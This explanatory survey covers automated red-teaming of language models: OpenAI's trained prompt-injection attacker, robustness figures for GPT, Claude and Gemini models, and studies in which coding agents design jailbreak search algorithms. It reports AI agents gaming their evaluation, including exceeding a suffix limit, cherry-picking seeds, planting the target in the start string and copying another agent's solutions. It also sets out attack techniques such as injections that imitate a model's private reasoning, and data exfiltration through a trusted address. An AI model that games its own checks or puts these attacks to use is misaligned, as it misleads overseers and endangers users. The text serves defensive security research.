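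### OpenAI's trained attacker

The four attacks on Gemini follow fixed procedures. OpenAI has gone further and trained the attacker. It had described reinforcement learning for this purpose in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns a browser agent. GPT-Red, the attacker that later did so much better than people in the contest scenarios, is a much larger version of the idea. Its training repeats these steps:

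1. The program picks a task from the ordinary training of OpenAI's models, such as research on the web, and one of several defending models.
2. It picks a place for the injection, usually the output of one tool, and a goal for the attacker, such as deleting a directory.
3. GPT-Red drafts injections, tries them on the defender and submits one. The program discards the practice runs.
4. Automatic checks reject an injection that breaks the rules, for instance by altering text that a real attacker could not reach. It earns nothing.
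5. The program inserts the injection and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to whether the attack worked and whether the defender finished its task.

The checks matter because a model rewarded for successful attacks will also find ways to meet the success criteria without a real attack. In the jailbreak tasks, for example, it could put forbidden content in its own message and ask the defender only to translate it. Wallace and colleagues reject such attempts because the answer gives the user no new information.

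An attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on one narrow type of attack. Training against many defenders worked better. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that had worked on one model often failed on the other eight, apparently because the attacker had learned to search for the weaknesses of the particular model it was attacking.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. Few outsiders could afford that much computation. OpenAI also often gives GPT-Red the token log-likelihoods of the defender's replies and a full record of what the defender did. An outside attacker who plants text on a web page normally has access to neither.

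One type of attack that GPT-Red found imitates the defending model's private reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on GPT-Red's output. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

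### How OpenAI separated training from testing

OpenAI separated its training attacks from its test attacks more carefully than Google DeepMind had in 2025. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defending model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out of training one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding.

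| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, withheld datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks in the public contest's scenarios | GPT-Red, searching afresh | under 4% succeeded |
| Replay of the contest's attacks | people | none succeeded |
| Direct injections, in the user's own message (GPT-5.6 Sol) | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |

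The failure rate runs from zero to nearly one half, depending on the test. The first row looks worst partly because OpenAI filled part of that test with the attacks that had worked best. Errors in the labels also prevent any model from scoring 100% on some of these tests. The test in the second row left out the protections that surround the model in a finished product, so its result probably overstates the danger to users.

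Three of the four rows rely on GPT-Red, which also supplied the training data. Withholding its best attacks is a useful test of whether the model can cope with harder examples from the same attacker, but it gives weaker evidence about a different attacker. Only the human attacks come from an independent source. People wrote those in 2025 as fixed strings for other models, so the perfect score comes from a static test. An adaptive attacker that had no part in the training would be a better check. An outside organisation could supply one if the developer let it test the model before release.

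### Claude and Gemini in the 2026 reports

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for robustness to prompt injection and for misuse of coding and computer agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the main figures from the model's system card. No attack succeeded in 129 browser-agent scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

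The absence of failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to the attackers in the test. The attackers also had only 15 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon failed more than twice as often against a copy of itself when the attacker had 320 attempts instead of 150. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's own card, reported that persistent attackers succeeded against an earlier Claude model more than half the time.

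Damianakis and Psounis quote Anthropic's more recent card for Opus 5.5, in which the company warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". They say that Anthropic's adaptive tests of coding and computer use deliberately favour the attacker.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, treats robustness to jailbreaks separately for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. For prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis say, Google now rewards its automated attacker for finding new manipulation techniques but not for rewording old ones. This is a sensible response to the problem of narrow training data. But they add that Google publishes neither its list of strategies nor any measure of how many the attacker covered.

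That omission makes the success rates hard to interpret. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a model holds out against the best attacker who uses only techniques of class c. If a test covers a set S of classes out of all the classes C, then

min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C.

The left side is what the developer measured, and the right side is what an attacker who can choose any class will find. They are equal only if the test included the class the model resists least. Figures from the same Google report, again relayed by Damianakis and Psounis, show how large the gap can be. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 60% of scenarios against an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, which disguises the injection as a new turn in the conversation, the model held out in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also use that technique, so it must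 have spent too many attempts on less effective ones.

### Work that people still do

None of these companies relies only on automated testing. OpenAI says it will keep using human testers and third parties. Google also still uses human testers on its office software, alongside other internal and external programmes for finding new attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes prompt injection as a problem developers do not "solve" and move on from.

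Human testers can fill gaps in GPT-Red's coverage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation and limited at injections hidden in images, even though its training included both. Nearly all of the successful attacks by Scale AI's testers had used several turns.

People also examine parts of a product that a test of the model leaves out. VentureBeat reports that the security company PromptArmor got Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's files, to send out confidential data. PromptArmor hid the injection in a file that looked like a harmless set of instructions, and the data left through an Anthropic web address that the software was set to trust. A more robust model might have ignored the file, but the trusted address was a flaw in the surrounding software, and a search that only varies the injected text would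 not have revealed it.

Gradient search is largely absent from this work. GPT-Red writes and revises text, as do three of the four attacks in Google DeepMind's 2025 suite. Wallace and colleagues object that discrete optimisation often needs white-box access, takes many queries and transfers badly to new models. These are good reasons for an outsider to avoid it, but they apply less to OpenAI, which has the weights and can run a new search on each model instead of relying on transfer. While a model's weights are secret, almost no one but the developer can find out what a gradient search would turn up, so the results matter less, but they would matter a good deal if someone stole the weights.

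## AI agents that write the search algorithm

GPT-Red and Google DeepMind's automated attacks generate text to give a model. An AI agent can also rewrite the program that searches for that text. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave this job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent wrote new variants of algorithms like GCG, ran them and built on the ones that reached a lower loss, but it wrote no jailbreaks or injections itself.

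The method comes from Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits a program that trains a small language model. Each round in Claudini has four steps:

1. The agent reads the code and results of earlier methods, including its own.
2. It writes a new search algorithm as a Python program.
3. It runs the program on a fixed set of targets, with a fixed suffix length and a fixed number of FLOPs.
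4. It reads the resulting loss, adds a note to a log and starts again.

A run lasted about 100 experiments. People occasionally stepped in, for example to switch the agent to another target model when progress stalled. A later revision of the paper repeated the work with other agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which averaged 19 minutes per experiment on five A100 chips. At the prices used earlier, 100 such experiments cost roughly $220 to $440 in computing, plus a $100 subscription.

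### The methods the agent started from

The agent had a library of 33 published methods, including GCG, ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA. Twenty-one of these search over real tokens, mostly by swapping them at chosen positions, as GCG does. Several were designed to fix particular weaknesses in GCG.

One weakness is that GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the old one. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, keep a running average instead:

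new average = μ × old average + (1 − μ) × current gradient.

With μ = 0.6, an old average of +1 for the token "tea" and a current gradient of −5 give a new average of −1.4. Averaging therefore reduces the influence of a single unusual gradient on the shortlist. In searches of only 20 steps on Vicuna, it raised the average success rate of universal suffixes from 38.1% to 48.6%, but the rates varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. For suffixes made for one request, the rate rose only from 75.0% to 76.0%.

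*TAO-Attack* (2026) changes how the program ranks swaps. GCG's estimate multiplies the length of the move from one embedding to another by how well the move aligns with the direction that lowers the loss. If "moon" is 10 units away with an alignment of 0.2 and "tea" is 1.5 units away with an alignment of 0.9, GCG scores them 2.0 and 1.35. It ranks "moon" higher, although most of that move is perpendicular to the direction that lowers the loss. TAO-Attack evaluates alignment first and length afterwards.

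Another variant, MC-GCG, changes several tokens at once by combining the best single swaps. I-GCG can use LSGM, which scales down part of the gradient as it passes back through each layer. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the gradient instead of computing it and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The backward pass is less than 1% of the computation in a standard GCG step, so predicting the gradient can save little unless the batch of candidates is much smaller.

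Eight methods use continuous relaxation, replacing each token with an adjustable blend of tokens. The difficulty, as with GBDA, is that a good blend may be far from any real token. ADC, which Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, narrows the blend as the search improves. After each step, every position keeps only its S heaviest tokens, where

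S = exp(number of target tokens the model still predicts wrongly).

S is about 20 when three predictions are wrong. When one is wrong, S is 2.7, so some positions keep three tokens and others keep two. When every prediction is right, S is 1 and each position holds a single real token. ADC runs 16 searches from different random starts because any one of them may get stuck.

Hu and colleagues report a success rate of 26.5% for ADC on R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG. HarmBench reports 5.5% for GCG on R2D2 and 14.2% with no attack. ADC lowers the same kind of loss as GCG, so effective strings existed for some requests where GCG failed to find them.

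The remaining four methods are gradient-free. They change tokens at random, or combine good strings as a genetic algorithm does, and keep whatever lowers the loss. They don't need access to the model's weights, only a way to score each string.

The library also includes a method for testing whether a suffix needs all its tokens. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) learns a weight for each position, deletes the tokens with low weights and restores them if the loss rises. On average, it removed 7.5% of a 30-token suffix (about two tokens) and 4.1% of a 20-token suffix (less than one token). Success rates did not clearly change, and the search took about 17% less time. Most tokens in these unreadable strings therefore contribute to the attack.

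### Forcing random tokens

Panfilov and colleagues compared the algorithms on a harmless task. Each algorithm must find 15 tokens that make the model write a target sequence of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The input contains no request or system prompt.

Random targets separate the quality of the search from knowledge about jailbreaks. When the target is "Sure, here is", a method can gain from a good template, a term that penalises refusals or a lenient judge. A random sequence has no meaning to exploit, and a trick that works for one sequence is unlikely to help with the next. The researchers also removed most of the jailbreak-specific parts of the published methods, so that every method worked on nearly the same problem.

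The task also has a known solution, because fifteen tokens leave room for the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. A high loss therefore means the search failed, whereas on a real safety test it could also mean the model is robust. The GPT-2 problems that Carlini and colleagues set had the same advantage.

The table gives losses on Qwen2.5-7B. The agents could see their scores on the training targets but not the test targets. For "conventional tuning", a program called Optuna tried 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 published methods, using earlier results to choose the next combination.

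| | Training loss | Test loss | Typical probability per test token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method (I-GCG with LSGM) | 3.78 | 4.02 | 1.8% |
| The same method after conventional tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 | 8.6% |
| Best method by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 | 2.6% |
| Best method by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 12% |
| Best method by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 77% |
| Best method by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 79% |

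These losses are averages per target token, so e raised to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability for one token. Raising that to the tenth power gives the probability of the whole ten-token sequence, which is about 4 in a billion billion for the published method, 2 in 100 billion after tuning and 7% for Claude's method. With Claude's method, each token has a typical probability of 77%, so greedy decoding will often write the whole sequence, but not always. The loss also varied widely between targets, so some were nearly certain and others remained out of reach.

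The agents' algorithms also did better than the published ones against models that developers had hardened against attack.

### Gains on some models and not on others

The next table gives test losses on five models, and Claude's method did not do best on all of them. The agent developed its methods on the first three and never ran them on the last two.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
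|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| Claude's best method | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

Claude's method did worse than the original GCG on Llama 2, although 44 of the experiments had used that model. On Gemma 2, the published version of ADC did better than anything Claude wrote. Claude's method has the lowest average over the five models, but a tester who used it alone on Llama 2 would have overestimated how hard the task was.

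Tuning also improved the published method GCG, cutting its average loss over the five models from 4.43 to 3.26, about as good as the best untuned method in the library. Panfilov and colleagues reasonably ask researchers who propose a new attack to compare it with tuned versions of old ones. But the Optuna tuning used only Qwen2.5, and settings that suit one model can raise the loss on another. Tuning lowered ADC's loss from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen2.5 but raised it from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2.

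A low rank on this benchmark is also weak evidence against a method. All four gradient-free methods had average losses above 10, but the researchers had removed the prompt templates, starting strings and judges that some of them depend on. Results also depend on the quality of the code. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox that reimplements twelve attacks, describes existing implementations as fragmented and often buggy.

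### What the agents changed

The agents mostly combined published ideas. Claude's first attempt on the random targets merged GCG with several later improvements and did worse than the best method in the library. Its sixth combined ADC with LSGM and beat the best of Optuna's 2,500 trials. Kimi independently arrived at the same combination, with different settings. This makes it less likely that Claude just had a lucky run, though both agents had access to the same library.

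Most of the later versions changed only settings, such as the learning rate and the number of random starts. The version with the lowest loss came from a family with 46 such variants.

When tuning stopped helping, Claude added mechanisms to escape local optima, which are strings that no small change improves. One version replaces some tokens at random when the search has gone too many steps without progress. Another run used iterated local search, which changes a few tokens of a finished string, refines it briefly and keeps the result if it is better. Panfilov and colleagues consider these additions the main source of new ideas. But on the random targets, the best version with such a mechanism reached a training loss of 0.37, compared with 0.12 for the record holder, which has no such mechanism.

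The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm, and they suggest that the set-up may be part of the reason. The agent could learn only from complete runs, while a human researcher would also try half-formed ideas and look closely at single failures.

Much of the agents' success came from the library, which gave them several years of human research to draw on. When an agent started from GCG alone, the best training loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 12% per token instead of 89%. That is worse than the 1.70 that Optuna reached by tuning a stronger published method. It is still a large improvement on GCG itself, so the agents did more than combine existing methods.

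### Gaming the score

In a separate run, Claude improved the algorithm until the training loss reached 1.19, then found no further improvements to it. From about the 95th version, it exploited the scoring by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, trying one random seed after another (a seed fixes the program's random choices), and starting each search from the best string of the previous one. The training loss fell to 0.03, but these versions were not effective on new targets.

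Each trick makes the comparison unfair in a different way. A longer suffix makes the problem easier. A lucky seed helps only on the targets where it was lucky. Reusing strings from earlier searches gets around the computing limit, because a chain of 50 searches uses 50 budgets even if the program reports only one.

Codex found a subtler shortcut within eight attempts. It put the target sequence into the starting string, which makes the model much more likely to write that sequence. This broke no rule and gave a test loss of 0.04, the lowest of all, but it is weak evidence of how well the algorithm searches. The researchers told Codex to stop and left the result out of the main comparison. In the experiment that started from GCG alone, Codex also found a Claude run on the same machines and began copying its solutions. The researchers rewound the Codex run to before that point.

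Testing on targets that the agent cannot see will reveal a lucky seed but not the Codex shortcut, which works on any target, so someone still has to read the code.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, took more precautions when they used the same loop to attack their own defence. They fixed the seed, suffix length, target, computing budget and test of success in advance, and chose between algorithms mainly by whether the attacks worked. The version they selected succeeded in three of the six development cases, while the version with the lowest average loss succeeded in none.

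### A minimum test for defences

Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defence should at least withstand attacks from such a loop, and that a defence which fails can't credibly be called robust. The second claim is right if the defence's developers say it resists attackers who have the weights. The test costs a few hundred dollars for a model of this size, which is too little to justify skipping it.

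The experiments by Shilov and colleagues are the best evidence that running the loop is worthwhile. Their defence limits how much each attention head draws on untrusted text. They tested it on 100 attempts to make an AI agent take an unauthorised action. The best black-box attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 10% of them. Kimi's published algorithm, used unchanged, succeeded in 2%. After 50 rounds of redesign by GPT-5.6 Sol, the new algorithm succeeded in 90%.

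Much of that jump came from the loop producing a better attack in general, since the redesigned algorithm also raised the success rate on the undefended model from 31% to 95%. The defence kept one measurable benefit, which was that reaching a 50% success rate took about three times as much computation as on the undefended model. A developer who had tested only with Kimi's algorithm would have been badly misled about how much protection the defence gave.

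Breaking a defence with the loop proves much more than failing to break it. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence against injections, reports that in its own tests an adaptive attacker got no reward at all against most of the defended models. The paper does not count this in the defences' favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

The difficulty of passing the proposed minimum also depends on the agent and its setup. On the random targets, GLM-5.1's best algorithm had a higher test loss than a published method after ordinary tuning. A developer who used GLM-5.1 could report that a defence had survived an agent-driven attack when Kimi would have broken it. Developers who claimed to have passed would have to name the agent, the number of experiments, the starting library and the computing budget.

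Agents may also do worse on defences with complicated code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al.) had earlier tested agents on breaking defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of the real ones.

The loop automates only the redesign of the optimiser, and people do the rest of the test. It needs the model's weights and a fixed target string. People also have to choose the loss, which can fall without producing any successful attacks.

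Other agents work without weights or a target string. *AutoRISE* (2026) lets an agent rewrite a whole attack program, and reports that this worked better than choosing from a fixed library, which worked better than adjusting settings. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), agents state why an attack should work before they try it, then check the explanation against what the target did. With one attempt per new case, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method.

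These systems replace the loss with a judge's verdict, which an agent can also learn to exploit. Mao and colleagues therefore have a separate critic review the agent's work every ten rounds, partly to check whether it is gaming the judge. Removing the critic lowered the success rate by less than two points during the search but by almost 18 points on new cases.
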